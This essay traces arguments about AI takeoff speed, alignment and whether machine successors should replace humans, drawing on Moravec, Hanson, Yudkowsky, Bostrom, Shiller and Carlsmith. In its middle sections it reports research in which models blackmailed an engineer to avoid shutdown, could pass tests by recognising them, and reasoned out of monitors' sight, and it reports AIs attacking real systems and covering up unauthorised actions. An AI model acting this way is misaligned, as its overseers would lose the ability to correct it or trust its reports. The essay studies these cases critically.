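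But people can also build the machines later. Suppose *p* is 50 per cent now and would rise to 90 per cent after fifty years of research, with a 5 per cent chance that some other disaster kills everyone in the meantime. Building now is worth 0.5 × 120, or 60, while waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 120, or about 103. Waiting is roughly Yudkowsky and Soares's position, since they want superintelligence someday but not yet. Someone who rejects it has to think that research will not help much, that the wait is very dangerous, or that *p* is already high.

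The example assumes that machines keep either all of our values or none of them. If machines that kept only some of our values produced a future worth 60 instead of 0, the original threshold would fall from 83 to 67 per cent. People also disagree about what each outcome is worth. Moravec counted even the wild machines in space as descendants, so he would probably not have given them 0. Different estimates of the odds may therefore not explain the whole disagreement, though they could be enough to cause it.

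### Hanson and Yudkowsky on speed

Those odds depend partly on how fast machines improve. If the improvement takes decades, people have time to notice that a machine has picked up bad motives and correct it, as in the period of tuning that Moravec planned, but if it takes only days, the motives must be right at the start.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), where "foom" means AI improving itself very quickly. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that finds a set of tools useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and continues until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Tools do help improve other tools,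 but he counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that people could use computers to make better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, without having become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs, or a single AI, to do better than Engelbart.

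Yudkowsky's answer was recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes one of its own resources. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. A better mouse saves an engineer some time but doesn't improve the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that improves the design of AI can improve itself. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs would build on their successes faster than human teams with tools.

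They also discussed how far the winner of such a race would get ahead. Hanson said this depends on things such as how easily rivals can copy one another. The ancestors of today's life seem to have eliminated every other form of life on Earth, but the first farmers and industrialists did not get nearly so far ahead, mainly because other people could learn what they were doing. Hanson thought this was a good sign, and if he is right, no single machine's motives will decide everything.

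Hanson at first wrote as if a competitor that dominated the others would be unfriendly by definition. Yudkowsky objected that a mind could be more powerful than all others and still be kind, if it cared about people. Whether a fast takeoff leads to a bad future therefore depends on the motives of whichever mind gets ahead.

### The pace of AI research in November 2026

By November 2026, AI was already speeding up research on AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (the plausible range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times). AI's own work probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and METR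 saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Readers cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of what it redacted could be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This supports Hanson's view that leaks help rivals keep up, but it also shows that a leading company will work hard to prevent them.

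Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted material.

Davidson (2026) thinks such readings run two claims together. In *Updates from METR report*, he argues that the findings are strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research. They are only moderate evidence that progress will then keep getting faster until it reaches superintelligence. He divides the feedback loop into three stages:

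1. More capable AI does more research work.
2. More research work adds to the total research effort, which also includes the computing power for experiments.
3. More research effort produces more capable AI.

Some invented figures show why the middle stage matters. Suppose that a 10 per cent gain in capability adds 30 per cent to research work. If computing power is scarce, this might add only 12 per cent to the total effort and lead to a further gain of 8 per cent. If each later round of gains is also four fifths of the one before, the process fades. With more computing power, the same extra work might add 20 per cent to the effort and lead to a gain of 13 per cent. Each round would then be bigger than the last.

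Davidson raised his estimates for all three stages, most of all for the first. Progress had already doubled in speed without extra growth in computing power, so he ruled out the view that a shortage of computing power would block any acceleration. But he thought a shortage might still slow progress later, and concluded that it "could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, and he doubts people could handle that.

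The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, is more confident. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the contributors said AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI development a lot. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If they are right, Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 was correct and Moravec's 2040 was too late.

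Other measurements make it less clear how general the acceleration is. METR also estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

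Models do worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which models designed new evaluations for METR. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones.

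Yudkowsky was right that AI would become an important input to its own improvement. But doubling the pace of research turns ten years of progress into five, far slower than the hours or weeks he told designers to prepare for in 2001. The uneven progress also weakens the hope that good values will develop alongside ability. Training may improve a machine's mathematics much faster than its motives, because a computer can check a proof but no such check exists for whether a machine cares about people.

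### What models learn from human writing

Moravec and Hanson expected machines to resemble people because the machines would learn from people. Today's language models are a reasonable test of this. They first learn to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it written by humans, and companies then train them further to be useful and safe.

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did terrible things in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, a model working as a company's email assistant discovers that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that such behaviour came mainly from a gap in safety training, rather than from later training accidentally rewarding it. Safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations,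 so a model that had to act on its own fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on. It treated the scenario as the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in such stories, a pattern it had probably learned from science fiction. Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI some other name.

The models had come to resemble people, but in this case apparently by learning from our stories about machines that betray us. A machine that learns from everything people write will learn about blackmail as well as kindness, and it still has to come to prefer kindness.

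Kutasov and colleagues then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on different material. They measured how often each copy misbehaved in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| About as much, with the AI also reasoning about its ethics | About 3% |
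| 85 million tokens of the same | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of an AI advising people about their own dilemmas | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped much less than examples that included good reasons. The advice result is more surprising, because in those conversations a person faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. Claude had written the advice and then revised it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that revision, the rate rose to 19 per cent.

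The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader audit. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test had not improved behaviour on that audit, which suggests that it mainly taught the model to pass the test. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later training by reward.

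This is good evidence for a modest version of Moravec's hope. A model can learn to reason well about other people's problems and then behave better in a very different situation of its own, which would be odd if it had learned only a list of separate responses. But researchers had to decide what they wanted and choose texts that taught it, so the improvement did not come from human culture in general. The models also gave somewhat different answers about their own beliefs and Claude's, which suggests that some of the good values may belong to a character the model has learned to play.

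Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers on that project, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he thought most current models were "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection and what a typical human would want, he thought it would be close, but he would probably pick Claude. This is one person's judgement, and he works for the company that made the model. Still, it is remarkable from someone who remains very worried about future AI, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on human writing gives a model no human values.

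More recent work at Anthropic is less encouraging. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned that Claude and other AIs had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions did not allow.

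Lindsey does not flatly contradict the earlier experiments, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training did not generalise. But by the time Lindsey wrote, Anthropic had used the better methods from those experiments on every Claude model since Opus 4.5, so the methods evidently help without solving the problem.

### Judging far stronger systems by today's models

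None of the models in these experiments could have taken over the world, so the experiments cannot show what a model would do if it could. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods will work as models grow more capable, and that aligning superintelligent AI is still unsolved.

Researchers can test whether a method keeps working on somewhat larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in a smaller model. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. If AI can do safety research this well, progress in alignment may speed up along with everything else. But Chen and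 colleagues deliberately chose failures that benchmarks can measure. They note that when humans must judge the results, a mistake by an automated researcher could go unnoticed.

Good behaviour in a test may also become weaker evidence of good values as models improve. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model is equally likely to have good or bad values. A model with good values passes a test 99 per cent of the time. One with bad values that cannot tell it is being tested passes 33 per cent of the time, so a pass raises the odds of good values from even to three to one. A more capable model with bad values might recognise the test and also pass 99 per cent of the time, in which case a pass would leave the odds even.

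This is Bostrom's treacherous turn, but failed tests are still informative, because a model with good values has little reason to fake blackmail. Researchers can also look for bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. However, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team is therefore working on ways to monitor the activity inside the network directly.

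Today's evidence counts against both extremes. A small amount of training on ethical advice improved a model's behaviour in dilemmas it had never seen, which would be unlikely if motives were like random draws from all possible goals. But researchers also had to train models not to blackmail. That training would have been unnecessary if machines simply inherited their makers' values, as Moravec expected.

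*Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, gives a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. It attributes this risk to people having only very crude tools for controlling how models generalise. Even if we generously read the remaining 70 to 80 per cent as the chance that human values carry over, succession in the invented example would be worth between 84 and 96, slightly less than a future in which humans stay in charge.

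## Would a future without humans be a loss?

That example left open whether any humans would still be alive in the future run by machines that share our values. If none were, many people would not prefer it to a future in which humans stay in charge. Even if everyone agreed that the successors were conscious, capable and decent, and that humans were gone, people could still disagree about whether the world had lost anything and whether anyone had done wrong in the process.

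### Making room for better lives

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), an article in the journal *Bioethics*, argues that the world would gain. Shiller, a philosopher, reasons roughly as follows:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. They can leave out many human faults, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
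3. People should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when the cost to themselves is comparatively low, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Land, energy and raw materials are scarce, and would support better lives if artificial beings had them.

Shiller concludes that, once such beings are possible, humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave its resources to them. He rules out force and suicide. Humans would have artificial children instead of natural ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the last. The final humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He calls this the "good and decent thing" for the species to do, but leaves open whether it is a duty.

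Shiller takes the first two premises for granted and defends the third with an argument from climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for our own profit. But climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so many of the people who suffer from the heat would never have existed under a different policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made them worse off. He infers that the wrong must lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more, regardless of who lives in each. It then seems arbitrary to object to choices that lower future well-being but see no reason to make choices that raise it.

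Another explanation fits the climate case equally well. Perhaps we owe future people, whoever they turn out to be, a decent life but not the best possible one. Someone who believes this can condemn leaving them a ruined planet and still see nothing wrong with having ordinary human children. Shiller says few people accept that we owe future generations little, but a duty to give them all a decent life is substantial.

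The third premise is hard to limit to humans. In a footnote, Shiller considers it about as plausible that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth for the same purpose. The first artificial beings would presumably also have to be replaced as soon as someone designed happier ones.

The fourth premise matters more than it may seem. If the successors can live elsewhere in the solar system, as Moravec expected, they can do almost as well without the tiny share of sunlight that reaches Earth, so removing the humans who stay there would add hardly any well-being.

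To people who think that struggle and imperfection give human life its depth, Shiller also replies that it would be remarkable luck if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery. Designers could give artificial beings whatever amount is best for them, including flaws such as gambling problems. To people who value humanity as they value giant pandas, he says that artificial beings could be more varied than humans, and that a few small human communities could survive for the sake of diversity. This last reply is sensible, but it no longer defends human extinction.

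He accepts that some readers will find the conclusion absurd and reject one of the premises because of it. He asks them to say which one, and to check that they are not just attached to their own species.

### What the successors would want

Shiller focuses mainly on how good the successors' lives would be. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that the successors' goals matter more in the long run. An AI can deserve kindness because it is able to suffer, and still want to do something worthless with the galaxies. Christiano worried that compassionate people would confuse deserving kindness with having good goals, and go from treating an AI well to being happy with whatever it chose to do.

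He thought that people who trust AI descendants are picturing children. One could just as well compare an AI to a corporation, such as an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe pursuing some strange equivalent of profit. Companies will also be able to train AIs to seem sympathetic. If people sympathise with every AI that seems sympathetic, they can't steer towards the ones that deserve sympathy.

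Under a demanding test proposed by Christiano, an unaligned AI is a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and the aligned AI's future is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor's future has to be at least nine tenths as valuable as an aligned AI's.

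Christiano's example of an AI that might pass is deliberately bizarre. People simulate the evolution of life on a computer until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show its members the real world and hand over control. If every civilisation in the universe did this instead of risking extinction, they would only be trading places. Each could first check that its simulated aliens would make the same offer to others, so that selfish civilisations didn't benefit. Christiano admitted that the plan was insane and hopeless as engineering, but it makes a case for some heirs who don't share our particular tastes, on the grounds that they came about much as we did and would treat others as we would want to be treated. One reader replied that anybody who would hand the universe to such aliens must expect them to have roughly human values, in which case they are hardly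 unaligned.

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett suspects that people expect so little of unaligned AI because they picture a paperclip maximiser. He bases this partly on his own Twitter poll, which is thin evidence. In any case, his complaint is about what unaligned AIs would be like, and here we assume that the successors are decent.

Even so, Christiano preferred an aligned AI to an unaligned one that would probably be good, because with an aligned AI people could keep thinking before they did anything irreversible. They could still choose to hand over control later, and they might never get it back once they did.

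The blogger Bentham's Bulldog draws nearly the opposite conclusion in a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, arguing that humans should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. The blogger considers this much better than keeping humans in control. The proposal is attractive if moral reflection leads towards the truth, as Yudkowsky once assumed. If it doesn't, people would be approving an AI's values when the AI may later replace them with values those people would hate.

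### Whose side the family comparison is on

Minsky thought it made little sense to divide the future into "us" and "them", and Page called it speciesism to favour humans over digital minds. In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery agrees that a definition of value that counts only "biological meat-humans" would be hard to justify. But she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and she wouldn't sterilise or kill her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people.

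Favouring humans isn't obviously a prejudice. A father who feeds his own daughter first need not think she is worth more than other children, and he can accept that his neighbours will feed theirs first. Similarly, someone who favours humans can still believe that a machine's happiness counts.

However, racists have also described their attitude as loyalty to their own kind. Favouring a daughter is more respectable because it comes from a shared life and not just resemblance. Few of us have ties like that to eight billion people, let alone to people who will live in ten thousand years. Partiality therefore gives us a strong reason to protect the people we know, and a weaker one to want humans to exist forever. The overlap between generations strengthens the weaker reason somewhat, since most parents want their children to be able to have children too.

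Panickssery says that biology built this preference into her. One commenter replied that the urge to hurt opponents is also built in and takes hard work to suppress, so people still need to reflect on whether an inborn preference is justified. Partiality also has limits. You may rescue your own child from a fire before a stranger's, but you may not take a stranger's kidney to save your child. On the same principle, it would be permissible to decline to build successors, because nobody wrongs a being by never creating it, but not to mistreat or destroy decent AIs that already exist.

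Moravec, Hanson and Sutton all compared AIs to children to make succession more welcome. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher thinks creating such beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. This may be a good reason to have artificial offspring, but human offspring would also outlive us.

Parents hope their children will outlive them, and many hope their children will do better than they did, but they would not normally agree to exchange their children for superior ones. If AIs are humanity's children, they are younger siblings of the human children already here, and a loving mother would not leave everything to her cleverest child and have the others sterilised.

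Shiller avoids part of this objection because he doesn't ask anyone to give up a child who already exists. The philosopher Julian Savulescu defends the principle that parents who can choose among possible children should pick the one likely to have the best life, and Shiller extends it to artificial children. Couples who accept the principle might well agree with him, but many parents would rather have a child of their own than the best child available, and people generally don't think worse of them for it.

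Comparing machines to children is also awkward for opponents of succession. Good parents influence their children's values without expecting to dictate them, and they don't lock up a decent child for being different. If we take the comparison seriously, it favours a future with room for both humans and machines.

A reader of Panickssery's essay suggested dividing up space. People who want an ordinary human world would get everything within a billion light years, and people who want to fill space with the best possible minds would get the rest. Another reader thought that no one can ever reach farther than about ten billion light years, which would make the human share roughly one tenth cubed, or a thousandth of the reachable volume. Someone else objected that ordinary people don't want to risk everything they care about for a small chance of someone else's utopia. That objection is about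 the danger of building the machines at all, and would lose its force if everyone knew the machines would be decent.

### Trusting the machines and controlling the future

Killing people on behalf of successors would be wrong even if the successors were excellent. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, develops this point in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), a 2024 essay series. In a lecture on the series, Carlsmith observed that the imaginary paperclip maker kills people, steals from them and overthrows their governments, all of which is wrong whatever it goes on to make. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with happiness could have the same reasons to do these things, because present-day humans are unlikely to be the happiest possible arrangement of their atoms.

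Carlsmith points out that people already know a good deal about living beside others whose values they think poor. If your neighbour spends his afternoons on a dull hobby in his backyard, you may not take over the space to put it to better use, though you may intervene if he is torturing someone there. Someone who agrees with Carlsmith can believe the successors' world would be better than ours and still condemn the people or machines that took ours away.

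Carlsmith doesn't conclude that we should simply trust AIs to respect such boundaries. He began the series with an essay on gentleness towards artificial minds, and his warning example is Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who tried to befriend grizzly bears until one ate him. AIs might deserve respect and still be as alien and dangerous as the bear.

The opposite mistake begins with what Carlsmith calls "deep atheism", a mistrust of both nature and intelligence itself. He finds it in Yudkowsky and considers some versions of it plausible. If neither nature nor intelligence tends towards good outcomes, someone with good values has to take charge, and anyone with different values looks like a threat.

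Yudkowsky argued that slightly wrong values could ruin the future if something powerful enough pursued them. But Carlsmith points out that humans' values also differ slightly from one another's. Some of his friends would be content with a future of blissful illusions, which Yudkowsky considers worthless. If you took Yudkowsky's argument to its limit, you would trust nobody except yourself, and not even yourself after a book had changed your mind. Carlsmith thinks many humans would make far better use of the universe than a paperclip maker would, so he takes this conclusion as a reason to examine the argument more carefully.

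A comment in a discussion titled *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* makes a similar point. If it were bad for us whenever powerful beings with other values joined the world, ordinary births would be bad for us too, yet few people think they would be better off if Earth had 800 million inhabitants instead of 8 billion. The comparison is fair for AIs that are about as strong as people and live under the same laws, but it is less reassuring about an AI that could overpower everyone, since no human has ever been able to do that.

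Hanson accused people who fear AI of hostility towards their own descendants, and argued that human values will change enormously even without AI. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith replies that some differences justify fear, such as a liking for murder, and that Hanson says too little to show that AIs won't differ from us in such ways. He finds the point about future humans more troubling, because if their values would horrify us even after careful reflection, we seem to have a reason to control them more.

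Carlsmith thinks it proves little if we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't control our values, since beings who loved suffering would be just as glad that we hadn't controlled theirs. He suggests asking whether the Greeks would be glad on reflection. If Aristotle would agree, after hearing the arguments, that slavery is wrong, then keeping later generations from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards.

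Carlsmith distinguishes choosing which mind will be created from altering one that already exists. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. If you divert it to a button that creates Bill, who has ordinary moral rules, you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Training an AI is less innocent, since developers repeatedly alter an existing system. Carlsmith thinks that some of what they do would be unacceptable if done to a human, and that AIs may at some point be able to suffer such wrongs.

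He still approves of deliberately influencing the future within ethical limits, and cites the eradication of smallpox as an example of people improving on nature. In a later interview on The Trajectory, Faggella's podcast, he described a worthy successor as a wiser civilisation that uses AIs as tools to help people think more clearly, not to replace them.

### Deciding what an heir should inherit

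In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue that we should build successors only as a last resort. They believe humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value", and that we should try to prevent our extinction. If climate change or an incurable virus threatens to kill everyone anyway, they want us to save as much of that value as we can by passing it to robots.

They borrow an argument from the philosopher Guy Kahane. If only Earth has sentient life, everything with value in itself may be here, and the end of life on Earth would end all value in the universe. This is a good reason to preserve sentient life, but it doesn't show that humans are irreplaceable, because conscious machines would be sentient too.

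Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that engineers could make the robots conscious. They take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans for a robot to learn her sick daughter's habits and replace the girl if she dies. Such robots could preserve memories, knowledge and good behaviour without feeling anything. Lavazza and Vilaça think these heirs would preserve part of humanity's value, and might even restore the rest by restarting life from its chemical ingredients. But someone who thinks that only experience has value would see little point in robots that never restarted life, because their world, like Bostrom's society, would have nobody to enjoy it.

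People probably could not build a robot copy of each of the billions of humans, so somebody would have to choose whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether to favour the young, exclude criminals or pick artists with rich inner lives. Choosing only the kindest people might not work, because a society also needs some toughness. They expect the common traits to include rationality, a reluctance to harm others and a liking for what humans like.

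Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that all the world's cultures could settle by vote which traits are good, so they would leave the choice to a machine learning algorithm, which people could first vote to trust. But the algorithm would need examples of good traits, and whoever supplied them would be making much of the choice. Lavazza and Vilaça know that data and designers can be biased, and ask for fairness and for decisions that people can inspect. These safeguards are useful against favouring one group, but they can't determine how much toughness a good society needs.

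The emergency they describe doesn't raise the hardest question about consent, because nobody in it chooses extinction. Panickssery also supports trying to build a worthy successor if extinction is nearly inevitable, but she rejects choosing to replace humans who could have survived.

### Changes people choose and changes forced on them

Panickssery accepts very gradual change if each generation approves of the next and nobody is replaced at any particular moment. She compares this to humans evolving from apelike ancestors. She contrasts it with a group of chimps who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. Even if the llamas' world is better, the chimps didn't agree to it.

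Writers on succession often fail to distinguish between humans voluntarily becoming machines and humans losing an evolutionary competition with them. In a 2003 essay in The New Atlantis, Charles Rubin summarizes the forecast as humans disappearing through "some combination" of the two. That is a fair summary of what Moravec and others predicted, but people who would happily do the first might fight to prevent the second. Minsky's plan to replace the brain piece by piece serves people who want to become machines but doesn't address the objections of those who don't.

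It also matters that gradual change isn't always voluntary, and that voluntary change needn't be gradual:

| Case | Gradual? | Chosen? |
|---|---|---|
| Each generation alters itself and approves of the next | Yes | Yes |
| Every person decides to upload next year | No | Yes |
| People keep upgrading their minds because they can't otherwise compete | Yes | Hardly |
| Well-meaning successors sterilise everyone at once | No | No |

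Moravec's own account of uploading moves from the first kind of change towards the third. Rubin quotes him as saying that survival will eventually require changes "not of our choosing", as uploaded people discard parts of themselves to keep up with competitors. Someone who freely chose to upload might then have little say in what followed.

Shiller wants humanity to go extinct without coercion, and says that nobody should stop people from having natural children. For that to happen, practically everyone would have to agree, and so would their children. If only one person in 10,000 refused, 800,000 people out of 8 billion would remain. If they and their descendants averaged three children per couple, and all those children grew up to have families, each generation would be 50% larger than the last. After 23 generations, or about 600 years, there would be more than 8 billion humans again.

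## One lineage or two?

Similarity between two forecasts does not show that one came from the other. In 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler wrote that humans were creating their own successors and should destroy every machine. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general. He later extended it to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner. His prediction closely resembles Vinge's Singularity, but Vinge's 1993 essay does not cite Adams, and Fisher and Severini note that most accounts of the movement overlook him.

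Julius Lukasiewicz, by contrast, had almost certainly read Good, or someone who quoted him. In a 1974 sentence that Muehlhauser quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Lukasiewicz wrote that human survival might depend on the early construction of "an ultraintelligent machine". Good had opened his 1965 paper in almost the same words, and "ultraintelligent" was his term.

When ideas do pass from one person to another, they tend to leave four kinds of evidence, and each can mislead:

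- The later writer cites the earlier one. But people also cite work that they read after making up their minds.
- The two met or wrote to each other. But opponents meet too.
- The later writer uses something too specific for coincidence, such as a number, a name or an odd example. It may still have come through a third person.
- The later writer names the earlier one as an influence. But memories are unreliable, and people like to choose their own ancestors.

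### Moravec among the Extropians

The Extropians knew Moravec personally. Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024) dates the group to 1988, when the philosopher Max More and a fellow student in California started a magazine called *Extropy*. The group held its first conference in April 1994. More edited the proceedings, which include Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1994).

*The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's website, calls Moravec "an Extropian stalwart and hero". It cites his 1993 remark to the writer Mark Dery that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket" as an example of how far some Extropians took their dislike of socialism. Yet Moravec also wanted everyone to have a pension from birth, so the essay is better evidence of how Extropians saw him than of his politics.

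The Extropians did not accept everything Moravec said. In February 1997, Max More told the Extropian mailing list that he had just talked with Moravec at a conference. Moravec had come to believe that someone with a sufficiently clever interpretation could find a mind in any object, even a wall or a coffee cup, so he thought uploading was pointless. More called the position suicidal and wanted to write a rebuttal.

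The list's members also read Moravec. On 31 January 2000, in a discussion of the densest possible computers, Yudkowsky referred readers to "Harvard Doesn't Publish Science Fiction", a set of essays by Moravec from 1988. That May another member put the article online and announced it in *Moravec article available* (Bradbury, 2000), saying that it held "Nothing much new for list oldies" but would be a great introduction for newcomers. Long-standing members evidently knew Moravec's ideas well by then.

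Two hours later Hanson copied out a section he "especially liked", in which Moravec argues that even an immortal being must keep changing to match its competitors, until nothing of the original remains. Moravec concludes that in the very long run it makes "no ultimate difference" whether machines carry on humanity's heritage alone or together with uploaded people, because the universe will shape both into the same thing. He assumes that competition never stops, whereas Bostrom later proposed a singleton to stop it.

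Moravec's influence is clearest in Hanson, who quoted him with approval in 2000. In 2023, Hanson used Moravec's phrase "mind children" and similar evolutionary reasoning to defend machine descendants.

Bostrom took Moravec's retina calculation as his lower estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec may also have influenced him indirectly, through Hanson. In *If Uploads Come First*, an article for *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if people learned to upload minds before they could build human-level AI. He argued that uploads could copy themselves so quickly and cheaply that wages would fall, and evolution would again strongly influence human values. He expected total wealth to rise and most uploads to value their lives, even if those lives were hard or short. Bostrom's 2004 scenarios use much the same mechanism, but he judged the result very differently.

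### The quarrel of December 1998

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also argued on the list about whether humans should insist on surviving. Yudkowsky thought at the time that insisting on it was immoral. On 6 December 1998, he compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could divert.

Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that people should climb aboard while the truck was still slow and try to get into the driver's seat. He now wanted the machines' moral system to value people's gradual change into posthumans as well as their survival. Because Yudkowsky feared a rigid definition of "human", Bostrom suggested a clause letting humans or their descendants overrule the other rules by democratic decision.

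Even if it were slightly immoral to favour human survival, he wrote, he would still do so "simply because we want to survive", and he would not vote to engineer "our own martyrdom". He added that even someone without this loyalty had reason to spare a few humans who refuse to upload, because the universe has plenty of room for them and human life might turn out to have great moral value. He also hoped to write a paper over the Christmas holiday on how to control a superintelligence.

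Bostrom and Yudkowsky both expected superintelligence and hoped that people would become posthuman. They disagreed about what to do if the machines had no use for people, and in this exchange Yudkowsky was closer to Moravec than to Bostrom. Yudkowsky later adopted Bostrom's position, but Bostrom had not needed to change his mind, so the fear of unaligned machines among these writers cannot simply be disappointed enthusiasm.

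Much of the list's early history is missing from the public archive. The list started in 1991, but subscribers had agreed to keep the early messages private, and Muehlhauser judged it nearly impossible to get permission from all of them. The archive does hold messages from 1996 and 1997. When a reader pointed this out, Muehlhauser said he had probably been wrong to think the private period ran until 1998. That leaves a gap of about five years, which covers the first Extropian conference and Hanson's article on uploads. The public messages may therefore understate what members took from Moravec or others.

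### Where Yudkowsky says his ideas came from

Yudkowsky does not name Moravec as an early influence in his main accounts of his youth. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he names *A Step Farther Out*, by the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, which he read at nine. Pournelle was answering people who thought the Earth was running out of resources, and Yudkowsky learned from the book to see scientists and engineers as the good side in a long fight against people who feared what they didn't understand.

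In the September 1998 message where he credited Vinge with the idea of the Singularity, Yudkowsky also mentioned growing up with a copy of *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*. That book, by the journalist Ed Regis, describes Moravec and his plans for uploading at some length. Moravec may well have helped inspire Yudkowsky's boyhood dream of uploading himself, though Yudkowsky did not later list him as a source.

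By his own account, Yudkowsky first worried about extinction because of an argument with other enthusiasts, not because of an outside critic. In 1997 or 1998, some of them claimed that defending against nanotechnological weapons would be easy, and talked of unassailable diamond walls. He answered that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon. During the argument he noticed for the first time that all intelligent life from Earth could be at risk, not just individual lives. He did not rethink his plan to build AI, but added the race against nanotechnology to his reasons for it.

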